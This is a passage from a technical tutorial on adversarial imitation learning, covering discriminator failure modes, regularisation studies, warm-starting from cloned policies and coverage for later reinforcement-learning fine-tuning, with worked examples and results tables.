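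A few passes on the right would correct this. If the learner passed on the right in 1% of episodes, AIRL's reward would be about 3.9 there and −0.7 on the left, so the policy would quickly shift to the right. But a policy that has become nearly deterministic may never pass on the right at all, because the only way from left to right leads through the obstacle.

The problem is visible in the values of D for each demonstration, but not in the averages in the log. In this example, D is 1/3 for the recordings that pass on the left and stays at 1 throughout training for those that pass on the right. The discriminator's overall accuracy stays at 75%, because it correctly classifies all of the learner's steps and half of the demonstrator's.

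There are several ways to get the learner to visit the missing behaviour:

- A bonus for entropy keeps the policy from settling on one behaviour too early.
- Episodes can start from states in the demonstrations, as Diwan and colleagues do for their humanoids, so that some begin on the right of the obstacle.
- The policy can receive a random code c at the start of each episode. A second network, Q, learns to identify the code from the resulting behaviour, and the policy earns a reward when Q succeeds. Different codes must then produce visibly different behaviour. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes methods of this kind.

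Orsini and colleagues note that people giving demonstrations often pause to think before they act. In that state, waiting is by far the most common action and the useful action is rare, so a policy that copies only the most common action would wait forever. Mode dropping also reduces coverage, which matters for fine-tuning because the true reward may favour the dropped behaviour.

### A reward that shifts as the policy learns

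The discriminator learns only to separate the demonstrator from the current policy, so its output is arbitrary in regions that neither visits. After an update, the policy may enter such a region and receive a high or low reward unrelated to how well it imitates the demonstrator. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* describes how an overconfident discriminator can give poor steps a D near 1. Under the reward −log(1 − D), a step with D = 0.999 receives 6.9, ten times as much as a step that matches the demonstrator (D = 0.5).

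Diwan and colleagues measured how unsteady the reward is. They trained AMP's walking policy on 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then froze it and kept training only the discriminator. The rewards still varied widely over repeated runs of the unchanged policy. They varied less for policies that had trained longer, presumably because their motions were closer to the recordings. In a second test, they altered recorded motions by increasing amounts. The discriminator's average output fell as the alterations grew, but at every level of alteration its spread was large compared with its mean.

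The frozen-policy test somewhat overstates the problem, since an unchanged policy gets different rewards in different runs even when the reward function is fixed. Storing one batch of the policy's steps and scoring it with each saved discriminator removes this variation, so any change in the scores must come from the discriminator.

The simplest remedy is to draw the learner's examples from a large buffer of past steps, so that the discriminator also trains on states the policy no longer visits. Orsini and colleagues found that the largest possible buffer worked best. Clipping extreme rewards is also common. It greatly helped FAIRL, whose reward formula contains an exponential, but helped only slightly with −log(1 − D) and not at all with the other reward formulas.

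A more ambitious solution limits how much the reward can change at once. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, measure progress by ℓ, the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions under the best policy for the current reward. They prove that

ℓ(new reward) ≥ ℓ_old(new reward) − C · ε.

Here ε is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair, and ℓ_old is an estimate of ℓ that uses the old policy, so computing it doesn't require training a new one. If the reward doesn't change, ε is 0 and the two sides are equal. Choosing the new reward that maximises the right-hand side can therefore never lower ℓ.

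The guarantee assumes a finite number of actions, bounded rewards and a policy that is exactly optimal at every round. The constant C is also very large. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 2.7 billion, so changing a single reward by a millionth would weaken the bound by about 2,700. The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with a much smaller coefficient, so the proof no longer applies. PIRO still limits how much the reward changes, by raising the coefficient when the change is above a target amount and lowering it when the change is below.

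### Cycling

The policy and the discriminator can also keep reacting to each other without converging. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced this problem to a game in which each side controls one number. As an illustration, suppose that a demonstrator always drives in the centre of a lane, at position 0, and the learner drives at position θ. The discriminator scores a position x as ψx, where a higher score means "more like the learner", so the learner's score is θψ. The discriminator adjusts ψ to raise this score, while the learner adjusts θ to lower it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0.

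If both make a step of size h at the same time, the updates are

θ ← θ − hψ

ψ ← ψ + hθ.

The squares of the new values sum to (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²), so every step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, this factor is about 1.005. After 100 steps, the pair is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, times as far from equilibrium as at the start.

Suppose the learner starts at θ = 1 and the discriminator at ψ = 0. While the car is to the right of the centre, ψ grows and pushes it left. The car reaches the centre after about 16 steps, but ψ is then at its highest and keeps pushing the car left, past the centre. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the whole circle takes about 63 steps. If the two take turns updating instead, they follow stable cycles with no sign of convergence.

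A penalty on the discriminator's slope stops the cycling. Subtracting (c/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective changes its update to

ψ ← ψ + h(θ − cψ).

From the same starting point and with the same step size, the results are:

| Penalty strength c | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.37 |

A penalty of strength 1 shrinks the distance to about 1% of its starting value, and a strength of 2 shrinks it further. At strength 10, the slope stays so close to zero that the learner hardly moves, much as in the Klask experiment.

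In a neural network, the corresponding penalty is on the squared gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its input, averaged over the real data. Mescheder and colleagues prove that GAN training with this penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the generator can match the data. On large image collections, training without a regulariser soon produced only a few kinds of image, while the penalty kept it stable. Changes to the loss alone have not solved the problem. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that training with a newer GAN loss also cycles without converging on this game and still needs a gradient penalty.

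Giving the two sides different learning rates did not help in the one-number game without a penalty, so *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) studies learning-rate ratios and gradient penalties together.

These proofs apply to imitation only by analogy, because a GAN's generator follows the discriminator's gradient directly, whereas a policy only receives a reward for the steps it has tried. In theory, it is also better to penalise the discriminator's gradient for departing from 0 than from 1, a common alternative that fails to converge on the one-number game. But Orsini and colleagues found that a target of 1 worked slightly better in most imitation tasks, although 0 worked much better for learning to hammer a nail from human demonstrations.

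Cycling appears in the logs as performance that repeatedly rises and falls while the average D on the policy's steps swings around 1/2. Cycling can make a policy lose a skill it has learned. One of Diwan and colleagues' AMP policies learned to walk but was worse again at 16 million samples. If the true reward is available, scoring saved policies on it and keeping the best limits the damage.

### What the largest controlled study found

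Most papers test a repair by changing one setting and holding the rest fixed, which can mislead because the best value of one setting often depends on another. Orsini and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing all settings at random. They first trained more than 120,000 agents, varying 57 settings. After removing clearly poor options, they trained over 250,000 more agents with 43 settings, and further experiments brought the total above 500,000.

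The ten tasks used eight environments. Five were simulated walking or running robots, and three required a five-fingered hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. Trained agents supplied demonstrations for all eight, and people supplied a second set for the door and the hammer. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every 20th step kept. An agent's score was its true return averaged over ten points during training, which favours fast learners. For each option, the researchers report the 95th percentile of the scores, roughly what someone could expect from the best of 13 random attempts.

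They compared seven regularisers for the discriminator:

| Regulariser | How it works | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Limits how much each layer can stretch its input | Limit of 1 |
| Gradient penalty | Penalises steep or flat slopes | Strength 1, target slope usually 1 |
| Dropout | Switches off random inputs and units during training | 50% of inputs, 75% of hidden units |
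| Weight decay | Shrinks the weights at every update | Coefficient 10 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of demonstrated and learner steps | α = 1 |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards less certain outputs | About 0.03 |
| PUGAIL loss | Allows for learner steps that are as good as the demonstrator's | Assumed share of 0.7 |

Spectral normalisation did best overall. Gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were level with each other and only slightly behind. This was surprising because dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning, but the researchers had not seen them used in earlier work on adversarial imitation. The best weight decay was much stronger than is normal in supervised learning.

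Agents did very well on the four easiest robots without any regulariser, but regularisation mattered for the humanoid and the hand. Papers that test a new regulariser only on the easy robots therefore provide little evidence about it.

The discriminator's learning rate mattered most without a regulariser, or with only an entropy bonus or the PUGAIL loss. In these cases, the best rate was 0.000001, which is 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude lower than the best rates for the reinforcement learning algorithm (0.0001 to 0.0003). The other five regularisers worked across a wide range of rates, which makes them easier to use. A discriminator with a single hidden layer was best on every task.

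Human demonstrations changed several of these conclusions. On the two tasks that had them, the PUGAIL loss beat spectral normalisation, and −log(1 − D) was the best reward. Orsini and colleagues suspect this reward did best because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, so the penalty stays finite when the agent cannot match the human exactly. Two tasks are too few for a general rule, but they show that settings tuned on an artificial demonstrator may not suit a human one.

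Scaling the inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often mattered more than the choice of reward or learning algorithm. It helped greatly on some tasks and hurt on others, so it is among the first settings worth testing, with and without scaling.

Later results show that these rankings depend on the task. Chirra and colleagues reused this study's regulariser settings on three simplified Atari games. Spectral normalisation was the worst choice for GAIL there, scoring 0.32, compared with 0.76 for weight decay and 0.85 for no regulariser, on a scale where the expert scores 1. Retuning might have closed part of the gap. All the tasks in the larger study had continuous actions and low-dimensional inputs, so its rankings are only a starting point for games, images or text.

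### Reward formulas and a proof about regularisation

The formula that turns D into a reward can also filter out some of the discriminator's noise. This seems to be why DAIL, the formula that a language model helped to find, trains more steadily than GAIL. Chirra and colleagues looked at ℓ = log D − log(1 − D) over the steps an agent visits. Most values lay between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that came from nearly random behaviour. At ℓ = −2, GAIL's reward is 18% of its value for a perfect match and DAIL's is less than 1%, so GAIL keeps rewarding steps that are hardly better than chance.

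The search scored each candidate by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of behaviour has to move to match another. By this measure, DAIL ended 20% closer to the demonstrator than GAIL on the game used for the search. The result did not depend on a single run, since an independent second search produced very similar formulas and a search on a different game had DAIL among its top five. DAIL still needs a balanced discriminator, because if every step has an ℓ far below −2, all the rewards are close to 0 and the policy again has no useful signal to learn from.

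*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to regularise both the policy and the reward. It combines a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference policy, with a penalty on the squared size of the reward. With K episodes of practice and N demonstrations, the remaining error is at most of order 1/K + 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds of comparable generality shrink only as 1/√K + 1/√N, so cutting them to a tenth takes about a hundred times as much data, compared with about ten times for the new bound.

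The faster rate holds for an error that includes the two penalties, with their strengths fixed. It does not hold for the plain difference in performance between learner and demonstrator. Other work has proved that the slower rate is sometimes unavoidable for that difference. Weaker penalties bring the two errors closer together but make the constants in the bound larger. The algorithm in the proof also relies on exploration bonuses that are hard to compute for neural networks. The proof does not explain why spectral normalisation or gradient penalties work, because penalising the size of a reward does not make it smooth.

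### Methods without a discriminator

Another way to avoid an unstable contest between the discriminator and the policy is to learn the reward before the policy starts to train, as Diwan and colleagues do with NEAR. NEAR adds random noise of 50 different strengths to the recorded motions and trains a network to estimate the direction from each noisy version back to the original. This gives a score that rises smoothly as a motion gets closer to the recordings. The policy first trains on the most blurred version of the score, which is informative even for clumsy motions, and moves on to sharper versions as it improves.

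NEAR did not imitate better than AMP overall. Over five runs per task, the average error in body position was 0.51 metres for both methods in walking, and 0.62 for NEAR against 0.65 for AMP in running. With only one recorded clip, AMP did better, with an error of 0.41 against NEAR's 0.66 for a mummy-style walk and 0.58 against 0.78 for a spinning kick. AMP's classifier only has to separate two sets of data, while NEAR has to model the demonstrator's whole distribution, which is hard with one clip. NEAR matched the smoothness of the recordings more closely than AMP on four of six tasks. NEAR's reward is not completely steady either, since returns often dropped when training switched to a sharper version of it.

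IQ-Learn and ValueDICE avoid training a reward and a policy against each other. IQ-Learn derives both from its critic, while ValueDICE rewrites the divergence between the two occupancy measures as an objective for a value function. Chirra and colleagues describe the results of both methods as mixed, with adversarial methods often performing as well or better. They add that both are harder to adapt to demonstrations without actions.

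In a recent comparison by Chen and colleagues, each method learned from a single demonstration, and the scores are mean true returns over five runs. Like PIRO, the earlier method ML-IRL tries to make the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible, but it lacks PIRO's limit on changes to the reward.

| | Ant | Humanoid | Walker | Hopper | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5,926 | 5,501 | 5,525 | 3,633 | 12,266 |
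| GAIL | 997 | 508 | 4,158 | 3,536 | 1,299 |
| AIRL | 991 | 281 | 73 | 14 | 2,251 |
| DAC | 924 | 76 | −3 | 3,322 | 9,645 |
| IQ-Learn | 3,590 | 1,848 | 3,023 | 3,425 | 3,826 |
| ML-IRL | 5,383 | 5,573 | 4,795 | 3,316 | 11,873 |
| PIRO | 5,967 | 5,955 | 5,644 | 3,362 | 12,587 |

PIRO matched or beat the expert on four of the five robots. IQ-Learn beat GAIL on three and lost to it on Walker and Hopper. ML-IRL already had most of PIRO's advantage over GAIL and AIRL, so limiting the changes to the reward accounts for only the rest. On harder tasks, PIRO was still the best method tested but fell short of the expert. It scored 9.4 to the expert's 26.9 in a medium-sized maze, and 254 to the expert's 1,063 on the pen task.

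The adversarial scores in this table are suspiciously low. Ghasemipour and colleagues got 6,024 from AIRL on their version of Ant with four thinned demonstrations. Here, AIRL scored 14 on Hopper and 73 on Walker, about what a robot would score if it fell immediately, which suggests an uncorrected bias towards short episodes. Chen and colleagues gave all methods the same batch sizes and number of training steps, which is fair in one sense but may disadvantage methods that are sensitive to their settings. PIRO is much slower than GAIL, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with 3 to 14.

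Methods labelled "non-adversarial" are not always stable. In the same comparison, f-IRL, which Chen and colleagues also class as non-adversarial, scored about 0 on Half-Cheetah and 362 on Hopper. ML-IRL and PIRO still raise the reward on the demonstrator's steps and lower it on the learner's, much as a discriminator does. A well-regularised adversarial method that handles episode endings correctly is therefore still a reasonable first choice, and ML-IRL or PIRO is worth trying if that method remains unstable.

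### Diagnostic table

| Sign | Likely cause | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy near 100%, D near 0 on all of the policy's steps | Discriminator too accurate | Lower its learning rate or add spectral normalisation |
| Accuracy near 50%, D almost constant, poor behaviour | Discriminator too weak | More discriminator updates or a weaker penalty |
| D high on training demonstrations, low on held-out ones | Memorisation | Smaller network, dropout or more demonstrations |
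| A classifier trained on first frames beats chance | Irrelevant features | Crop or remove inputs, match starting conditions |
| D stays near 1 on some demonstrations only | Dropped behaviours | Start episodes from demonstrated states, add an entropy bonus |
| Scores for one stored batch jump between saved discriminators | Shifting reward | Larger buffer, smaller changes to the reward |
| Performance rises and falls repeatedly | Cycling | Gradient penalty, keep the best saved policy |

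## Starting adversarial imitation from a cloned policy

Starting GAIL or AIRL from a cloned policy often saves few environment steps, and the policy can end up worse than one that GAIL trained from a random start. Ho and Ermon suggested the approach in the original GAIL paper. It could save steps because behavioural cloning takes none, whereas adversarial imitation takes many, partly because the policy starts from random behaviour.

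### Why the cloned skill disappears

When the adversarial stage begins, the policy is already trained but the discriminator and critic are not. Suppose a clone picks the right door 80% of the time in the first room of the corridor. A discriminator with random weights might give D = 0.45 for the right door and 0.55 for a wrong one. With the reward −log(1 − D), the right door gets 0.60 and the wrong door 0.80, so the first updates make the wrong door more likely. If they cut the chance of picking the right door from 80% to 70% in every room, the chance of passing all ten rooms falls from 10.7% to 2.8%. The same updates do less harm to a policy with random weights, because it hasn't learned anything yet.

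Suppose this clone and a flawless demonstrator visit the room equally often. A discriminator that had already learned to tell them apart would give D = 1 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.56 for the right door and 0 for the others. The rewards would be 0.81 and 0, and the clone would improve from the first update.

A randomly initialized critic can do similar damage. In methods such as SAC, the policy moves towards the actions with the highest critic values, and those values are arbitrary at first.

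### Experiments with cloning followed by GAIL

In their large study, Orsini and colleagues tried initializing the policy with behavioral cloning before adversarial training. The policy usually got worse quickly at the start of adversarial training, and the overall gain was very small in most environments. They attribute the early drop to the discriminator and critic, which are still random at that point.

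Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020) got worse results in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*. The table gives mean true returns over three training runs. The second-to-last row shows their own method, which adds a cloning loss to GAIL and gradually removes it.

| | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4,067 | 4,501 | 3,593 | −3.9 | 6,513 |
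| Cloning alone | 2,967 | −389 | 1,776 | −86.7 | 789 |
| GAIL from a random start | 2,733 | 4,547 | 3,036 | −9.8 | 6,718 |
| Cloning, then GAIL | 1,238 | 3,808 | 14 | −9.8 | 712 |
| GAIL with a fading cloning loss | 3,942 | 4,558 | 3,554 | −8.0 | 6,800 |
| Random actions | −327 | −923 | 15 | −136.7 | −3 |

On Hopper, cloning followed by GAIL did no better than random actions, and on Walker it reached about a tenth of GAIL's score. Scores on Ant varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. In a grid world where the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door, performance fell to 0 after the cloning stage and never recovered. The harm was smaller on a car-racing task with image inputs, where the combination scored 595, more than GAIL alone (420) but less than cloning alone (695).

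An untrained discriminator cannot fully explain these failures, because Jena and colleagues had also pretrained the discriminator to separate the demonstrations from the cloned policy's runs. They suspect that the warm start caused the failures. A network that first trains on part of the data sometimes generalises worse than one that trains on all of it from random weights, and their cloning stage used only 70% of the demonstrations. That might explain a slightly lower final score, but it is unlikely to explain a collapse to random behaviour on Hopper. Another possible cause is the critic, which shared its hidden layers with the policy. Training it from scratch could have changed the features the cloned policy relied on.

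### OLLIE's diagnostic

In *OLLIE*, Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested the discriminator's role more directly. They prepared initial policies for Half-Cheetah with plain cloning and three other methods that learn from recordings alone. With a random discriminator, GAIL made all four policies worse at first, a problem they call discriminator misalignment. The initial drop disappeared when they ran each initial policy for more than 100 episodes and trained the discriminator thoroughly on those runs before updating the policy.

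Since this repair changed only the discriminator, the randomly initialized critic probably caused little of the damage on this task. It may matter more when the critic and the policy share layers.

Running 100 episodes for the diagnostic is practical in most simulators. At 1,000 steps per episode, it takes 100,000 steps, while GAIL can need 25 million. Yue and colleagues consider 100 episodes impractical, which may be true for a robot that can break.

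### A matching discriminator without the extra runs

OLLIE computes a suitable discriminator from recordings. It uses a few expert demonstrations and, usually, a larger set of imperfect ones:

1. Train a classifier d to tell the expert's steps from the steps in the combined recordings. The ratio d / (1 − d) estimates how many times as common a step is in the expert's data as in the combined data.
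2. Find the occupancy measure closest to the expert's that some policy could actually produce in the environment. The recorded transitions supply the information about which states follow which actions. The result is a weight y for each step, which is how many times as common the step would be under this policy as in the combined data.
3. Train the initial policy by behavioural cloning on the combined recordings, multiplying each step's loss by y.
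4. Build the initial discriminator from the two ratios:

D = [d / (1 − d)] / [d / (1 − d) + y].

For example, suppose a step makes up 3% of the expert's data, 1% of the combined data and 2% of the new policy's expected behaviour. Then d is 0.75, d / (1 − d) is 3 and y is 2, so D is 3/5. The usual formula for the best discriminator gives the same answer, 3% / (3% + 2%). (The OLLIE paper defines D as the probability that a step came from the learner, so its formula gives 2/5.)

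The match is exact only if both networks are accurate and the cloned policy behaves as step 2 predicts. In practice, GAIL then keeps training both the policy and the discriminator.

Yue and colleagues tested OLLIE on 20 tasks, including robot walking, navigating mazes, and controlling a robot hand and robot arms from camera images. It consistently outperformed the earlier methods. Its policies did not lose their skill when GAIL training began, and they often reached the expert's level within ten episodes. OLLIE also did well on two image-based arm tasks where GAIL failed when it started from a random policy.

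Some of this advantage comes from better initial policies, which learned from 1,000 imperfect recordings that plain cloning did not use. The table compares the policies before any practice, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task and number of expert demonstrations | Cloning | OLLIE |
|---|---|---|
| Hammering a nail, 10 | 6 | 46 |
| Hammering a nail, 300 | 106 | 101 |
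| Moving a ball, 10 | 0 | 31 |
| Moving a ball, 300 | 102 | 103 |

With 300 expert demonstrations, plain cloning already matched the expert on both tasks, so OLLIE's extra training stage added nothing. It is most useful when expert demonstrations are scarce and imperfect recordings are plentiful.

### Pretraining the policy and the reward together

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analysed mathematically what cloning leaves unrepaired. They bound the average shortfall of the learner's return over K rounds of adversarial training by a sum of several errors. One is the policy error, the distance between the initial policy's action probabilities and the demonstrator's, which cloning reduces. Another is the reward error:

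(lead under the true reward − lead under the initial reward) / K,

where the lead is the demonstrator's return minus the initial policy's return. Cloning the policy does not improve the initial reward, so the paper identifies this error as the main remaining loss. The other errors come from the limited number of demonstrations and from the policy updates themselves.

Their method, CoPT-AIL, uses the clone's own log-probabilities as the initial reward:

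r(s, a) = log π_clone(a | s).

If the demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy, log π_E is a shaped version of the true reward, so it gives the demonstrator the same lead over other policies as the true reward does. Because the clone approximates π_E, a single round of cloning provides both the starting policy and a reasonable reward, the log of the clone's action probabilities. In the corridor, if the clone picks the right door 80% of the time and splits its mistakes equally among the others, this reward is −0.22 for the right door and −2.71 for each wrong one.

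In AIRL, the same idea is to start f as a copy of log π_clone. D is then 1/2 at every step and AIRL's reward, f − log π, is 0, so the reward doesn't change the clone until the discriminator has learned a real difference between the clone and the demonstrator. For this to work, f must be able to depend on actions, which rules out the state-only reward that transfers best to new environments.

The new reward can also favour short episodes, because log-probabilities of discrete actions are never positive. Without discounting or an entropy bonus, getting through 13 rooms without a mistake would earn −2.90, less than the −2.71 for choosing a wrong door immediately. Tasks whose episodes can end early would therefore need absorbing states or another correction.

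The main theorem says that, with N demonstrations, CoPT-AIL's reward error is at most of order

C · S · A · H² / (K · N),

apart from logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the number of steps per episode. C is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often the clone reaches a state to how often the demonstrator does. If the clone enters a certain dead end in 20% of episodes and the demonstrator in 0.1%, C is at least 200. The total bound is better than a known bound for adversarial imitation without pretraining once N exceeds roughly C · √(SAH²/K).

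This theorem covers only problems small enough to list every state and action. It also compares CoPT-AIL with a method that pretrains nothing, so it doesn't prove that pretraining the reward helps beyond pretraining the policy. If rewards have a limited range, the reward error is already small when the clone is good. The clone and the demonstrator then visit nearly the same state-action pairs, so even a random reward gives them similar returns.

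The experiments provide better evidence that pretraining the reward matters. Xu and colleagues used eight simulated control tasks, with 10 or 20 demonstrations each and three runs per method. When they pretrained only the policy, learning was about as fast as with no pretraining, and it was unstable on two tasks. Pretraining the reward as well made learning faster and steadier, especially on two walking tasks. On all eight tasks, CoPT-AIL also learned at least as fast as the earlier methods, including OLLIE run without its imperfect recordings.

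The researchers measured the reward error on six tasks. Pretraining the reward reduced the error on five of them, for example from 56.8 to 1.5 per step when a simulated walker had to stand. Errors as large as 56.8 are possible because the network's rewards were not limited to the range from 0 to 1 assumed in the proof. On the sixth task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the error went from 2.7 to −10.8. A negative error means the initial reward overstates the demonstrator's lead. This seems to have done no harm, since CoPT-AIL still learned that task much faster than earlier methods.

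### Keeping a cloning loss during adversarial training

The method of Jena and colleagues avoids a separate cloning stage. It trains a policy from random weights on

α · cloning loss + (1 − α) · GAIL loss.

The weight α starts at 1 and halves every ten iterations, falling to about 0.03 after fifty. The policy therefore learns mostly from the demonstrations while the discriminator is still poor, then mostly from the discriminator. The method came close to the expert on most of the simulated robots and scored 733 on car racing, where the expert scored 740. In a test with only one demonstration, a larger fixed α sped up early learning but lowered the final score, which supports reducing α over time.

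*Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar supervised loss to AIRL. It also adds random noise to the policy's actions, because a policy that copies the demonstrator too quickly leaves the discriminator with little to learn from. The noise decreases across the samples of each batch, so the discriminator gets a mix of near-expert and clearly altered actions. The discriminator can also use the true reward, through a penalty on the difference between the learned and true rewards on the demonstrator's steps.

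On five standard control tasks, Hybrid-AIRL learned faster and more steadily than AIRL. To test the learned rewards in two-player limit poker, the researchers trained one agent on each and played both against a standard agent that had learned from the game's actual payoffs. The Hybrid-AIRL agent won 96 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, while the AIRL agent lost 693. Professionals consider a margin of 50 meaningful.

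The poker result shows that Hybrid-AIRL's reward was much more useful than AIRL's, but it does not show which change was responsible. The paper does not report the weight on the true-reward penalty, so some of the gain may come from the true reward rather than from better imitation. Also, the opponent was only a basic agent.

When demonstrators solve a task in several ways, a cloning loss can make a simple policy average them, as in the obstacle example. Gradually reducing the weight on this loss may let the discriminator correct the averaging.

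### Mixing demonstrations into the policy's training data

In standard adversarial imitation, only the discriminator is trained on the demonstrations, so the policy has to find the rewarded behaviour by exploration even though the demonstrations already contain it. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy and critic on both the learner's runs and the demonstrations. In the corridor, the critic would then have data on the tenth room from the start, before the learner had reached it. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) uses the same approach, putting expert samples into the learner's replay buffer.

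Ren and colleagues prove that the policy only has to do as well as the demonstrator on average over the rewards the discriminator produces, rather than find the best behaviour for each one. This can greatly reduce exploration, although the guarantee for their simpler method, HyPE, depends on strong assumptions about the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm. A second method, HyPER, learns a model of the environment from demonstrations and the policy's own experience, then trains the policy inside that model, starting from states in the demonstrations.

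On simulated walking robots with 64 demonstrations, HyPE and HyPER both reached the expert's level with fewer environment steps than the alternatives. On a harder task, a large maze for a four-legged robot, earlier interactive methods scored zero, and HyPE made some progress but did worse than plain cloning. HyPE beat cloning only when the researchers could restart the robot from demonstrated states. HyPER beat cloning without such restarts and needed about a tenth as much interaction to match it.

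Orsini and colleagues found only minor gains from replaying demonstrations, usually with 16 to 64 learner steps per expert step. On Humanoid, even one expert step per 256 learner steps clearly hurt performance. They suggest that a discriminator already gives frequent rewards, so the policy needs less help finding them, and that an overfitted discriminator may score the demonstrated steps too highly. Their 11 thinned demonstrations would make overfitting more likely than the 64 that Ren and colleagues used. Replaying demonstrations therefore seems most worthwhile when exploration is hard and there are enough demonstrations.

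### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Main cost | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Train the discriminator and critic on the clone's runs before updating the policy | About 100 episodes | Practice is cheap and a good clone already exists |
| OLLIE | Extra networks and offline training | Expert data are scarce but imperfect recordings are plentiful |
| Initial reward from the clone's log-probabilities | Care with early episode endings | The clone is good and there are no other recordings |
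| Fading cloning loss | Tuning how fast the loss fades | Someone is starting from scratch and wants a simple method |
| Demonstrations in the policy's training data (HyPE) | An algorithm that can learn from old data | Exploration is hard |
| Learned model with restarts (HyPER) | Learning an accurate model | Real practice is expensive and the environment is predictable |

The fading loss is a sensible first choice for a new project because it needs no extra data or networks. If a cloned policy already exists, pretraining the discriminator and critic is the simplest way to test whether misalignment is the problem. If performance still collapses, giving the policy and the critic separate networks is worth trying before a more complicated method.

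All of these repairs still require time, and usually environment steps, for imitation. When a true reward is available and the clone occasionally earns it, fine-tuning can start from the clone without an adversarial stage.

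## Choosing an initial policy that reinforcement learning can improve

The imitator with the best score is not always the best starting point for fine-tuning. Suppose two imitators each face 100 corridors with different layouts. The first always gets through 50 of them and never gets through the other 50. The second gets through each corridor in 10% of its attempts. The first has five times the success rate, but it never earns a reward in half of the corridors, so reinforcement learning can't improve it there unless training in the other half carries over. The second earns some reward in every corridor, so fine-tuning can make success more common in all 100.

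### Coverage

Wagenmaker and colleagues express coverage as a number. A policy π covers the demonstrator's policy π_E with parameter c if, for every state s, every action a and every step of the episode,

π(a | s) ≥ c · π_E(a | s).

If the demonstrator takes an action 20% of the time and c is 0.1, the policy takes it at least 2% of the time, so it needs at most ten times as many tries on average to sample that action. Coverage only concerns actions the demonstrator takes, so good coverage doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will find anything better.

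A clone can easily have a c of 0. Suppose the demonstrator in one state takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. If the data include four visits to that state, the probability that B never appears is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In that case, a clone that estimates probabilities by counting actions gives B a probability of 0 and never takes it. A neural network rarely outputs exactly 0, but a probability of one in a million has the same effect in practice.

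Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that such a gap can make fine-tuning useless. They construct two environments and a demonstrator for which, if a clone learns from fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy restricted to the clone's actions comes within ε of the demonstrator's expected reward. No number of practice runs with the clone can guarantee a good policy in both environments. The theorem concerns small numbers of demonstrations, since 1/(20ε) is only five for ε = 0.01 and 50 for ε = 0.001.

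### The cost of uniform noise

An obvious fix is to make the clone act at random with some probability α. Every action then has a probability of at least α/A, where A is the number of actions. But the clone also acts at random in states where it would otherwise act correctly. In the corridor, a flawless clone with α = 0.05 picks the right door with probability 0.95 + 0.05/4, or 0.9625. It gets through ten rooms 68% of the time and a hundred rooms 2% of the time.

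Noise small enough to preserve the clone's performance adds very little coverage. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that, on some tasks, a noisy clone keeps cloning's performance guarantee only if the noise level α is at most of order H²S log T / T, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and T the number of demonstrations. The coverage parameter c is then at most of that order divided by the number of actions, A. As the number of demonstrations grows, less noise is allowed, so the policy needs more tries to find a missing action.

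### Posterior behavioural cloning

Posterior behavioural cloning adds randomness only where the demonstrations leave doubt. Ordinary cloning picks the single demonstrator that fits the recordings best. The posterior version averages over all possible demonstrators, giving more weight to those that make the recordings more probable. If every set of action probabilities is equally plausible at the outset, the average is

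π_post(a | s) = (n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A),

where n(s) is the number of recorded visits to state s and n(s, a) is the number of those in which the demonstrator took action a. The formula amounts to adding one imaginary observation of each action. With three actions, and a demonstrator that took the first one on every recorded visit, the probabilities are:

| Recorded visits | Cloning | Posterior |
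|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| 4 | (1, 0, 0) | (5/7, 1/7, 1/7) |
| 100 | (1, 0, 0) | (101/103, 1/103, 1/103) |

After four visits, the other two actions could still be part of the demonstrator's behaviour, so each gets about 14% probability. After 100 visits, each gets about 1%.

Even a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step can be too much in a long task. With 100 perfect demonstrations of the ten-room corridor, the posterior policy picks the right door with probability 101/104 in each room and gets through all ten only 75% of the time. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore mix the posterior policy with the clone. A mixture of 90% clone and 10% posterior gets through the corridor 97% of the time and can still try any door.

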